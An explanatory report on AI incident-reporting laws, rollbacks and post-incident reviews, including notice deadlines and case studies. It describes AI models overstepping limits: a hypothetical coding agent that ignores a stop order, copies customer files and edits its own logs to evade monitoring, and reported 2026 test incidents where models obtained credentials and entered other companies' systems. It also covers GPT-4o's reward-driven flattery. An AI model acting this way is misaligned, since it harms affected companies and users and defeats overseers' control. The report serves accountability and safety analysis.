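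In California, the developer would probably have nothing to report. Nobody tampered with the weights, the model didn't deceive its developer, and one injury is far below the scale of a catastrophic risk. The only other ground for reporting is loss of control, which SB 53 doesn't define, but the phrase doesn't normally cover a wrong answer to an ordinary question. The same reasoning applies in New York and Illinois, and it would apply even if the customer died.

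If she instead lived in France and the developer had signed the Code of Practice, the developer would have 15 days to report a serious injury, or 10 days to report a death, from when it learned that its model was involved. It would probably find out from the retailer. The retailer would have no duty to report under the AI Act, because its assistant is not a high-risk system, though product-safety or consumer law might still require it to notify someone.

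Suppose that after an update, a chatbot agrees with almost everything its users tell it, including that they should stop taking their medicine. The developer rolls back the update after four days, and there are no known injuries. None of the state laws requires a report, and neither does the Code of Practice if there is no sign of serious harm.

The developer should keep the file open, though. Suppose a family writes three weeks after the rollback to say that their son stopped his medication after talking to the chatbot and is now seriously ill. If the developer then has good reason to suspect a connection, the Code's 15 days start from that point. A developer that had deleted the faulty version and its logs would struggle to work out whether the family was right.

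In the EU, providers may also have to report incidents that injured no one. If a hiring system ranked women lower than equally qualified men, this could breach laws that protect fundamental rights, and from December 2027 the provider would have to report it within 15 days.

**Loss of control over an agent.** A developer's coding agent ignores an instruction to stop, copies customer files to an outside server and keeps working for six hours. Engineers cut off its access and go back to the previous model.

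In the three states, who must be told depends on details the engineers may not know on the first day. If nobody was hurt and the agent didn't try to hide what it was doing, the incident probably isn't reportable, however alarming it was. If the agent edited its own logs to evade the monitoring system, the deception category could apply even without an injury. The developer would then have to judge whether the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, which seems plausible for an agent that can hide a six-hour theft from its developer. If the agent's actions had injured someone, for example by disabling equipment in a clinic, the developer would have to report the incident. If lives were still at risk, it would also have to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering the danger.

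Under the Code, the developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not the agent was deceptive. This would shorten to two days if there was a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer should probably start drafting both reports while engineers are still reading the logs, because 72 hours is very little time to determine whether the agent was deceptive.

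### Reports filed, penalties and federal action

By early December 2026, no authority seems to have announced an incident report or a penalty under any of these duties. This is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because only California's law and the EU's duty for general-purpose models have been in force, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries starting in 2027, but these will be anonymised and combined, so readers may not be able to tell which model was involved. New York's summaries begin in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

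New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, and that the office that will receive incident reports has opened registration for large developers.

Congress could still override all three state laws. A bipartisan House draft in June would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft seems to have become law, and Illinois passed its act despite the Trump administration's opposition,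 so developers should plan for January 1.

The states have also prepared for a federal reporting system. Each law allows officials to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard instead of the state's own. New York would still require a copy of every report, and Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required independent audits.

### Are the injury thresholds too high?

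Critics can make a strong case that these laws miss most of the events that lead to rollbacks. GPT-4o's flattery, Grok's antisemitic posts and unprompted answers about "white genocide", and the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension were among the best-known AI failures of 2025 and 2026, but from what is publicly known, none would have met California's definition. The legislature's findings in SB 53 describe reporting as a way to keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", yet three of the four incident categories require that harm has already occurred. The legislature chose this deliberately. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

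One argument against a lower threshold is that regulators would receive too many reports. Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a day and one in ten million contains advice that could seriously hurt someone. If the company had to report every such answer, it would send 100 reports a day. If an analyst can read ten a day, the regulator would need ten analysts for that company alone, and a report about a model deceiving its developer might wait behind dozens about bad medical advice. Companies might also report everything to protect themselves, which would add to the backlog.

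This is a good argument against reporting every harmful answer, but a weaker one against reporting rollbacks. A developer's models may give millions of bad answers in a year, while the developer may withdraw a widely used model for safety reasons only a few times. A rule requiring frontier developers to send a short, confidential notice of each safety-triggered rollback would produce few reports, each about a fault the company itself considered serious. The EU's broader definition may also soon show whether regulators can handle more reports, if the AI Office publishes how many it receives.

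Requiring developers to notify an authority whenever they go back to an older model could discourage them from doing so. A developer may prefer to patch the system prompt and leave the faulty model in service. The rule would therefore need to cover restrictions and emergency prompt changes too, and it shouldn't treat the notice as an admission of fault. With those conditions, it seems better than the present rules, under which a developer could withdraw a model because its advice had caused a death and still not have to report it in California.

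## Who must be told after a security-triggered rollback, and who sends the notices?

A break-in can bring a company under laws on personal data, cybersecurity and investors, which are older and broader than the AI-specific ones. These laws don't mention rollbacks either, but some have much shorter deadlines. The EU's rules for banks, for example, can require a first notice within four hours. The company that was responsible for the data or ran the affected system must usually send the notice, so one break-in at a developer can require the developer, the retailer and a bank to notify different authorities.

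### How a breach changes the response

Operators usually want to restore the old version as soon as possible after a safety failure, but rushing to do so after a break-in can destroy evidence, bring back a version the intruder also altered, or leave the intruder with access to the system.

Intruders often leave traces in places that a rebuild wipes, such as a server's memory and access logs. The security team should copy these before anyone restarts the machine, and keep the copies where the intruder can't reach them. It should also record who has handled the copies, in case of a prosecution. Altered weights are evidence too, so the developer should keep a copy offline. Cloud companies delete some logs automatically, so the retailer should ask its provider on the first day to keep them.

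Choosing an older version is also harder. Suppose Developer A, which runs the model behind the retailer's assistant, discovers on February 1 that someone has altered the September version's weights. It learns from its logs that the intruder first got in on November 12. The March version predates the break-in, but the intruder may have reached its storage and altered it too. Developer A should check the stored file against its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if they do. The checksum must have been recorded before November 12 and kept somewhere the intruder couldn't reach.

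A matching checksum proves only that the file hasn't changed. If the intruder had corrupted the training data, a model trained on it would be faulty from the start and its checksum would still match. Developer A has to cancel any stolen keys and passwords before it restores anything, or the intruder could alter the restored version too. The retailer can't check a hosted model's weights itself, so it should use its second target, from Developer B, until Developer A confirms in writing that the March version is clean.

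Early publicity can help an attacker. It can prompt the intruder to delete logs or use the stolen data quickly, and if it describes the flaw, others may try to exploit it elsewhere. Some laws account for this risk. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a national response team that receives a report can delay sharing it with other countries' teams on justified cybersecurity grounds, according to the European Commission. California's SB 53, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires state officials to "strongly consider" a developer's cybersecurity before they pass on an AI incident report.

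These are reasons to delay publicity, but they rarely justify delaying a confidential report to an authority, and they don't justify leaving users in danger. If altered weights make the assistant recommend mixing two cleaning products, the retailer should immediately tell customers to ignore the advice, though it doesn't have to explain how the intruder got in.

### The general laws

The table is current as of early December 2026. A CSIRT is a national computer security incident response team, ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CISA is the US one.

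| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law (in force) | The controller, which decides why and how to use the data | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours from awareness; affected people without undue delay |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive (in force through national laws) | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including cloud providers | Incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | CSIRT or other national authority | Early warning in 24 hours; fuller notice in 72 hours; final report a month after that notice |
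| EU Cyber Resilience Act (reporting duty in force since September 11, 2026) | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Actively exploited vulnerability, or severe incident affecting a product's security | CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or a month after the 72-hour notice for an incident |
| DORA, the EU's financial-sector rules (in force since January 2025) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Major technology incident | Financial regulator; also clients whose financial interests it affects | 4 hours from classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours from awareness; second report 72 hours after the first; final report a month later |
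| US securities disclosure rule (since December 2023) | Companies that file public reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Cybersecurity incident that the company determines is material to investors | SEC, in a public filing | Four business days from that determination |
| CIRCIA, the US critical-infrastructure reporting law (duty not yet in effect) | Covered infrastructure organisations | Qualifying cyber incident; ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours from payment |

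Under the GDPR, a personal data breach can happen without an intruder. If a fault makes the retailer's assistant show one customer's address to another, the retailer may have to report it, even though a safety failure triggered the rollback. The retailer is normally the controller of its customers' data, and the developer is a processor, which handles the data on the retailer's behalf. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. EU data protection authorities generally treat the controller as aware of the breach only once the processor has told it, so a delay by the developer also delays the retailer's notice.

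**NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act.** A retailer that sells its own goods is probably outside NIS2, but a developer that also provides cloud services may be covered. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products, such as a desktop app and the remote servers it needs to work. A hosted model that the retailer reaches over the internet would probably not count as a product by itself. According to ComplexDiscovery, a manufacturer must notify the CSIRT and ENISA at the same time. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies previously disclosed vulnerabilities mainly on a voluntary basis.

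The **SEC filing** is the only notice in the table that is public from the start. It can leave out technical details that would hamper the response, and the US Attorney General can delay it on national security or public safety grounds. The company must decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material, so it can't put off the filing indefinitely by putting off that decision. Banking associations asked the SEC in 2025 to withdraw the rule requiring this filing, so a company should check the rule's current text.

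The final CIRCIA rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). CISA had already missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for finishing the rule. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

US states have their own data-breach laws. New York and California generally give a company 30 days to notify affected residents. These laws mostly cover sensitive details such as passwords and card numbers, so a leaked list of names and delivery addresses might require a notice in France but not in New York.

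### The EU has no single reporting point yet

The EU's shared reporting platform covers only the Cyber Resilience Act. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) explains that manufacturers use it to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. It opened on September 11, 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026).

A separate proposal, also part of the "Digital Omnibus", would create a single entry point for reports under several laws. It is not yet law, unlike the part of the Omnibus that amended the AI Act. Taylor Wessing lists GDPR, NIS2, DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act among the laws the proposal would affect. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states agreed on a negotiating position on October 21, 2026. They still need the European Parliament's agreement.

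Slaughter and May expect the entry point to take effect at least 18 months after the law is approved, with a possible extension of six months. If the EU approved the law in January 2027, companies could use the entry point from July 2028 at the earliest.

The entry point would also leave most of the reporting work in place. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* says that NIS2's thresholds, deadlines and recipients would stay the same. For GDPR, the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, but the 72-hour deadline still applies. The proposal did not cover AI incident reports, according to Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification*, so a developer would still file those separately.

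### Voluntary reports and contracts

A company with no legal duty to report may still want to tell a cybersecurity agency, which can recognise the same attacker in several companies' reports. CISA introduced a more detailed form on November 9, 2026. Mascellino notes that a federal programme can protect the information from disclosure. According to Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, a separate US law protects companies that share threat information, and industry groups asked Congress in November to renew it for ten years. A company should check that this protection is in force before relying on it.

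Contracts can specify what the laws leave vague. GDPR requires Developer A to tell the retailer "without undue delay", and the contract could set a limit of 24 hours. It should also require Developer A to state in its first message which model versions and data may be affected, whether the March version is clean, and which keys the retailer should change. The retailer needs a telephone number, since the intruder may be reading its email.

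Cloud providers need early notice too. If Amazon or Google runs copies of Developer A's model, altered weights may have reached their servers, and only they can stop those copies. If an intruder could have reached the refund tool, the retailer should also tell the company that processes its refunds. Insurance policies often require prompt notice to the insurer.

### The 2026 testing incidents

In 2026, several developers' models entered other companies' real systems while being tested for hacking ability. These incidents were security breaches for the companies whose systems the models entered, but safety failures for the developers, because nobody had broken into the developers' own systems.

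| Developer | When its model got in | When the developer knew | When the affected companies knew | When the developer told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 11–13 at Hugging Face | After the intrusion had been contained | Hugging Face was already responding | July 21 |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | July 24 | July 27, from Anthropic, which reached two of the three | July 30 |
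| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By September, from Anthropic | September |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | August 5 |
| Google | May | End of July | Unclear | September |

The FBI knew about the intrusion before OpenAI did, according to WDEZ. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review started on Thursday, July 23, and the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By Friday it had identified three incidents. On Monday it notified Irregular, the company that had built the test environments, and the three affected organisations. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed anything.

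Anthropic's three days is fairly quick compared with most legal deadlines. But in the most serious case, the model had obtained passwords or similar credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. That company would surely have preferred to be told on Friday evening. If the rows included Europeans' personal data, the company's 72-hour notification period under GDPR probably began only when Anthropic called. After these incidents, Anthropic asked its outside testers to adopt the new practices described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These cover isolation, advance checks, clear limits and live monitoring, but set no deadline for warning an outside company.

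Meta said a configuration mistake by Irregular had given its model internet access, CTV News reported. Google learned at the end of July about incidents in May at three companies and decided they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google may well be right about the law, because no injury is known and the three state AI laws would probably not have required a report even if all of them had been in force. But OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find its own incidents within three days, which is a good reason to publish at least a short account once the affected companies are safe.

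The EU's Code of Practice might have required Anthropic to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, by July 29. It isn't clear whether Anthropic told any authority. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained on September 2 that Anthropic had not answered when he asked whether it had told any government body about cases of models acting outside their authorised containers. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter in August calling for federal disclosure rules for tests of frontier models.

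Anthropic paused tests and some higher-risk training after the incidents but did not withdraw the models. It argued that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. This is a reasonable defence of keeping Opus 4.7 in service, but it doesn't cover Mythos 5, which partners use without those cybersecurity safeguards. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing safety practices for those partners.

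Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. On July 30 it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had described the real internet as a simulation. On August 31 it blamed both operational security and the models' behaviour. In September, after further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. It also regretted relying so heavily on what the models said they believed. A company that used the first explanation to decide whom to notify could have left out its safety team for weeks.

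### A breach that gives no reason to change the model

Some break-ins never reach the model. Suppose an intruder gets into Developer A's office systems through a supplier's software and copies salary records and some customers' contact and account details, but doesn't reach the model weights, the source code or any conversations.

Returning the model to an earlier version would not protect anyone. A developer can rule out a rollback only after checking the access logs and checksums for its weights. It must then block the attacker's way in and notify people.

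Contact details and salary records are personal data under GDPR, so a company in this position has to assess the risk to customers and employees. If the intruder turned out to be a security researcher, the unauthorised access would still be a breach, but the risk might be lower if the researcher could be trusted to delete the copies. A customer such as the retailer would have no reason to switch to another model, but it would have reason to want a notice, because a criminal with its account details could send its staff a convincing fake message from Developer A.

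### A timed example

Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday, February 1, 2027, Developer A's engineers discover all of the following at once. An intruder has altered the weights of the model and copied customer data, including passwords. The altered model has given dangerous advice, one user is in hospital after following it, and others may be about to do the same. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

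- Developer A is a large frontier developer and files public reports with the SEC. It has signed the EU Code of Practice.
- NIS2 covers its cloud service, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers its desktop app, whose users include Europeans.
- The New York and Illinois AI laws are in force, but the CIRCIA duty is not.
- At 13:00 on Monday, Developer A tells two of its customers, the retailer and a European bank. The intruder has copied data about the retailer's European customers.
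- The bank classifies the incident as major at 17:00.
- Developer A decides on Wednesday that the incident is material to investors.
- Everyone uses the same time zone and sends each notice at the last permitted moment.

| Deadline | Sender | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, February 1, 21:00 | Bank | First DORA notice (4 hours from classification) |
| Tuesday, February 2, 09:00 | Developer A | Warning of imminent danger to the police or another suitable authority; NIS2 early warning; Cyber Resilience Act early warning (24 hours) |
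| Thursday, February 4, 09:00 | Developer A | New York report; Illinois report; fuller NIS2 notice; fuller Cyber Resilience Act notice; GDPR notice for its own app's users (72 hours) |
| Thursday, February 4, 13:00 | Retailer | GDPR notice (72 hours from Developer A's call) |
| Thursday, February 4, 21:00 | Bank | Second DORA report (72 hours from the first) |
| Saturday, February 6 | Developer A | EU Code of Practice report on the breach (5 days) |
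| Tuesday, February 9 | Developer A | Public SEC filing (four business days from Wednesday) |
| Tuesday, February 16 | Developer A | California report under SB 53; Code of Practice report on the injury, unless the first report covered it (15 days) |
| Wednesday, March 3 | Developer A and the retailer | Notices to any affected residents of New York and California (30 days) |
| Thursday, March 4 | Developer A and the bank | Final NIS2, Cyber Resilience Act and DORA reports (one month from the previous report) |

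Developer A has to send eight notices in the first three days, while its engineers are still working out which version is clean. The AI Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems isn't counted here because it won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Some of the most useful messages have no fixed deadline and should go out on Monday. Users need to know to ignore the advice, and people whose passwords the intruder copied need to change them. If Developer A waited until 13:00 on Wednesday to call the retailer, the retailer's GDPR deadline would move to Saturday, but criminals would have two more days to use the passwords.

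In reality, Developer A would probably learn the facts one at a time. Suppose it learned only on Thursday at 09:00 that someone was in hospital. Altered weights count under the three state laws only if they lead to death or injury, so the New York and Illinois reports would be due on Sunday at 09:00 and the California report on February 19. The data breach deadlines would not move, so each notice needs its own recorded start time.

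### Assigning the notices

One person cannot prepare eight notices in three days and also run the repair. The table shows how Developer A might divide the work. Each deputy covers only one role because a bad incident may need all six people at once.

| Role | Deputy | Notices this person owns | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident lead | Head of operations | Alert to the other five; warning to the police or another authority | First credible sign of a break-in or serious harm; for the warning, discovery of imminent danger |
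| Safety lead | Senior model evaluator | California, New York and Illinois reports; EU Code of Practice reports | Discovery or reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred; for the Code, learning that the model was involved |
| Security lead | Senior security engineer | NIS2 and Cyber Resilience Act notices; cloud providers; voluntary reports to agencies | Awareness of a significant incident or an exploited vulnerability |
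| Privacy officer | Second privacy specialist | GDPR notices; US state data-breach notices | Reasonable certainty that the breach affects personal data |
| Legal counsel | Named lawyer at an outside firm | SEC filing and any request to delay it; insurer | Determination that the incident is material; for the insurer, the terms of the policy |
| Customer contact | Head of customer support | Notices to the retailer, the bank and other deployers; public status page | First sign that a customer's data or model may be affected |

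The retailer needs the same roles, though a small company may give two of them to one person. Its privacy officer has the most urgent legal deadline, and its customer contact writes to shoppers.

An early warning only helps if it reaches the person responsible for the notice. According to Casar's letter, OpenAI acknowledged in its own report that an internal team saw unauthorised communication by its models as early as late May, but that nobody escalated its significance. Any employee should therefore be able to alert the incident lead without first proving that something serious has happened.

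### When the cause is unclear

If the incident lead can't tell whether a fault came from the model or from an intruder, both the safety track and the security track should start. Suppose the retailer's assistant suddenly starts approving refunds of $500. The cause could be a bad update or a stolen password. If only the safety team investigates, it may restore the old prompt and overwrite any traces an intruder left. If only the security team investigates, the assistant may keep paying refunds while the team searches the logs.

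Starting a track means calling the lead, saving the evidence and recording what the company knew and when. No notice has to go out at this point, because each lead then decides whether there is a duty to notify. The safety lead can close the safety track if the model behaves normally on the saved tests and in live conversations. The security lead can close the security track once the logs, keys and checksums show no sign of unauthorised access.

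If the second track takes three people four hours each at $100 an hour, it costs $1,200. If starting it late would cost $100,000 in lost evidence and penalties, starting it at once is worthwhile when the chance of needing it exceeds 1.2%. A company with 30 unclear cases a year would spend $36,000, mostly on cases where the second track finds nothing.

The security and safety teams will also have conflicting aims. The security team may want to leave the faulty service running for an hour to watch the intruder, while the safety team wants it off. If anyone could be hurt, the incident lead should stop the harmful function first, even if that alerts the intruder. Without the early record, nobody can tell whether the New York report is due on Thursday or Sunday, though lawyers may dislike having that record.

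## What should a post-incident review establish?

A post-incident review is a written inquiry into what happened, why, how the response went and what will change. Software engineers call it a postmortem. The reviewers start from the same record of who knew what and when that sets the notice deadlines, and they should answer five questions:

1. When did the fault begin, when did someone notice it, when did the operator act, and when did the last user leave the faulty version?
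2. Which causes combined to produce the fault, and why did the tests miss it?
3. Did the replacement target work?
4. Which notices were due, and when did each one go out?
5. What must be true before the model returns?

The times in the first answer divide an incident into three parts. Detection time runs from the start of the fault until the operator recognises it. Decision time runs from that point until the operator acts. Restoration time runs from that action until nobody is using the faulty version.

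Suppose the retailer changes its assistant's prompt at 10:00 and the assistant starts paying some refunds twice. A customer emails about a double payment at 11:00, but nobody sees the pattern until an engineer checks the payment log at 16:00. At 16:20 she switches refunds off and starts a rollback, and the last scheduled job stops using the faulty version at 18:10. Detection took six hours, the decision 20 minutes and restoration 1 hour 50 minutes. A faster rollback would not have prevented any double payments, because refunds were already off, but acting on the customer's email when it arrived would have prevented more than five hours of them.

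The new prompt is only one cause. The refund tool accepted two payments for the same order, and none of the saved tests covered a customer who asked twice. If the retailer corrects only the prompt, the next careless edit could cause the same damage.

To answer the third question, the retailer compares its rollback record with what happened. The March version may have answered as well as the tests predicted but sent more customers to the staff queue than the staff could handle. To answer the fourth, the retailer should also list the notices it decided it did not owe, with the reason for each, in case an injury comes to light later.

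### Reviews without personal blame

Many software teams write these reviews without blaming individuals. They assume that people acted reasonably given what they knew, and look for what made the mistake easy to make. The main benefit is better information. An engineer who expects to lose her job for changing a prompt may not say that she changed it, and her colleagues may then spend hours searching the logs to find out.

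Blaming someone can also end an inquiry too early. xAI attributed Grok's "white genocide" answers in May 2025 to an unauthorised edit. If a company only dismissed the person responsible for such an edit, a single employee could still get around its code review.

A blameless review can hide responsibility, especially at the top of a company. "The process failed" might mean that an engineer mistyped a setting, or that an executive read the testers' objections and launched anyway to meet a deadline. In the second case, customers and regulators have a fair interest in knowing that the executive accepted a known risk. A sensible compromise is to describe decisions by role ("the head of product approved the launch after reading the objections"), handle discipline in a separate inquiry, and give no protection to anyone who deliberately caused or concealed the fault.

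### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published its full review on May 2, 2025, four days after it began the rollback. Willison, who had found the company's first explanation thin, compared the review to a good outage postmortem, except that the fault was in a model's personality.

OpenAI updates a ChatGPT model by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. During training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score the answers, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting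 flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If feedback makes up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.6 to 5.4. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 6.6 to 6.4, even though nobody intended to reward flattery.

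OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, including those of behaviour, and trial users seemed to like the model. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users.

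Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against its favourable metrics. It chose to launch, and later called this "the wrong call". The released model complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

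**The timeline.** Measured from the start of the release, the episode divides as follows:

| Part | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. | At least 2 days |
| Decision | OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night and started the rollback on Monday, April 28. | Less than 2 days, and probably less than 1 |
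| Restoration | OpenAI moved traffic back to the previous version gradually, to keep the service stable. | About 24 hours |

OpenAI gave no exact times, but detection must have taken the longest. It lasted from Thursday to Sunday, which is at least 48 hours, while the period from Sunday to Monday was at most 48 hours.

If the delay is measured from the testers' doubts, which came before April 24, the longest part may instead have been deciding what to do about a warning OpenAI already had. Better monitoring after release would have shortened the episode by a day or two, but a rule that such doubts delay a launch might have prevented it.

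**The promised reforms.** OpenAI promised to:

- treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only indirect or qualitative and trial users like the model;
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and improve its automated evaluations and user trials;
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch;
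- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

OpenAI did not report how many people used the faulty version, whether it harmed anyone or which role in the company approved the launch. It also gave no sycophancy scores for either version, so readers can't tell whether the restored version, which OpenAI called "more balanced", was good or merely better. This matters because staff had begun discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o well before the April update. OpenAI described its account of the causes as an early assessment, which is reasonable four days after starting a rollback, but a company that publishes so quickly should publish an update when it knows more.

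There is some evidence that OpenAI kept its most important promise. In September 2026 it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over behaviour problems of the kind it had promised would block a release. But two months later it released GPT-6.2 Astra despite a regression in honest reporting, so the promise evidently leaves room for judgement. The record on communication is more mixed, since ChatGPT began moving emotional conversations to another model in September 2025 and named that model only to users who asked. It is hard to judge from outside whether hands-on testers now have more influence.

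OpenAI also appears to have told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety, that it had successfully tested a rapid rollback of a full model within the previous 12 months. The answer dates from July 2025, so the test may have been the April rollback itself.

### How other companies explained their failures

Anthropic has published two comparable reviews, one in September 2025 on the infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers and one in April 2026 on Claude Code. xAI published a shorter explanation of Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025.

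| Review | Cause | How long the fault lasted | Remedy | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | Training changes that were harmful in combination | About 5 days | Prompt change, then rollback | An account of training and testing, without scores |
| xAI, Grok | An update that brought back old instructions | 16 hours | Bot paused; old code removed | The harmful instructions and the new system prompt |
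| Anthropic, September 2025 | Three separate infrastructure bugs | 8 to 30 days, longer on some platforms | Rollbacks and a routing repair | Dates, shares of requests and code samples |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Two deliberate changes and a bug in Claude Code | 4, 15 and 34 days | Reversals and a repair | Dates, causes and some test results |

How long a fault lasted is a poor measure of how well the company responded, because some faults are harder to overlook than others. The fault that ended soonest was also the most offensive, a chatbot praising Hitler in public, which a company can hardly miss. A programming assistant that gets slightly worse can go unnoticed for weeks.

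xAI could have stopped Grok sooner, and pausing it before investigating would have done little harm. According to the company's statement, quoted by Engadget, the update happened at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, and xAI noticed the bad replies the next morning. Sixteen hours after the update was 3 p.m., so the bot apparently kept posting for at least three hours while xAI investigated.

xAI found the cause with ablations, a good method in which its engineers removed or altered instructions to see which ones changed the bot's behaviour. They traced the problem to a few lines, including instructions to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to fear offending people. When a post was hateful, Grok tended to reply in the same spirit. This is more specific than Elon Musk's explanation on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But xAI's statement, as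 Engadget reported it, did not explain how the old instructions got into the update or why no test caught them.

Anthropic's 2025 review best explains why the company's tests failed. Anthropic found that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark score could stay steady while users received visibly bad answers. One bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions, yet it affected Sonnet 4 for eight days. Users' reports conflicted because the three bugs affected platforms differently. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a routine traffic change made that day. The company has since added checks for unexpected characters and promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

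Anthropic also closed part of this incident too early. A notice that Willison (2025) quoted in *Anthropic status* on September 9 listed as resolved a bug that had affected Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added that the bug had also affected Opus 3. Anthropic, by then more cautious, also reversed the change for Sonnet 4, although it could not reproduce the bug there. Before closing an incident, an operator should check every model that runs the changed software, including those that nobody has complained about.

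In the Claude Code review, Anthropic again found that users' complaints had a real cause. For example, the bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic had meant to clear the reasoning only once, to shorten the wait for users returning to an idle session. Seven months after promising more sensitive tests, Anthropic had again relied on users to find a fault, this time in the surrounding product rather than the servers.

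The companies at fault wrote all of these accounts. Anthropic's are the easiest to check, because an outside engineer can follow the code and compare the dates with users' complaints. OpenAI's is harder to check, because nobody outside the company could repeat the training of GPT-4o with and without the feedback signal.

### When may the model return?

A model should not return to use just because its developer has changed something. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a better approach. OpenAI suspended access to an internally used model, trained for long tasks, after it failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught. The company then turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, and added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of single steps. It also gave users a better view of the model's work and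 more control over it. It restored limited access only after taking these steps.

A new test is useful only if the faulty version fails it. Before the retailer brings back its January prompt, it should run the double-refund test on the prompt as it was that Thursday. If that version passes, the test does not detect the fault, and a pass by the repaired prompt would not show that the repair worked.

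The retailer also needs to run the new prompt enough times to detect a failed repair. If the old prompt paid twice in 2% of refund conversations and the repair had no effect, the new prompt would complete 50 independent runs without an error 36% of the time. By the same rule of thumb as for replacement targets, the retailer needs about 150 error-free runs to rule out a 2% error rate.

For the retailer, reasonable conditions for the prompt's return would be:

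- The faulty version fails the new test, and the repaired version passes it in at least 150 runs.
- The repaired version still passes the older tests, including all past failures.
- The refund tool now refuses a second payment for the same order, so another bad prompt could not cause the same loss.
- An alarm would detect a recurrence within an hour, and someone has tested the alarm.
- The March version stays ready until the repaired one has handled a normal week.
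- The head of customer-service systems has approved the return in writing.

If a developer can't find the cause, it may still be able to bring the model back with a safeguard that blocks the harm, as Anthropic did when Fable 5 returned with a new classifier. The conditions for its return should then include a limit on how many harmless requests the safeguard may block and a date for reviewing the safeguard.

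### How independent are the reviewers?

A company that investigates itself chooses which facts to publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, and said they would "report incidents", among other tasks (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

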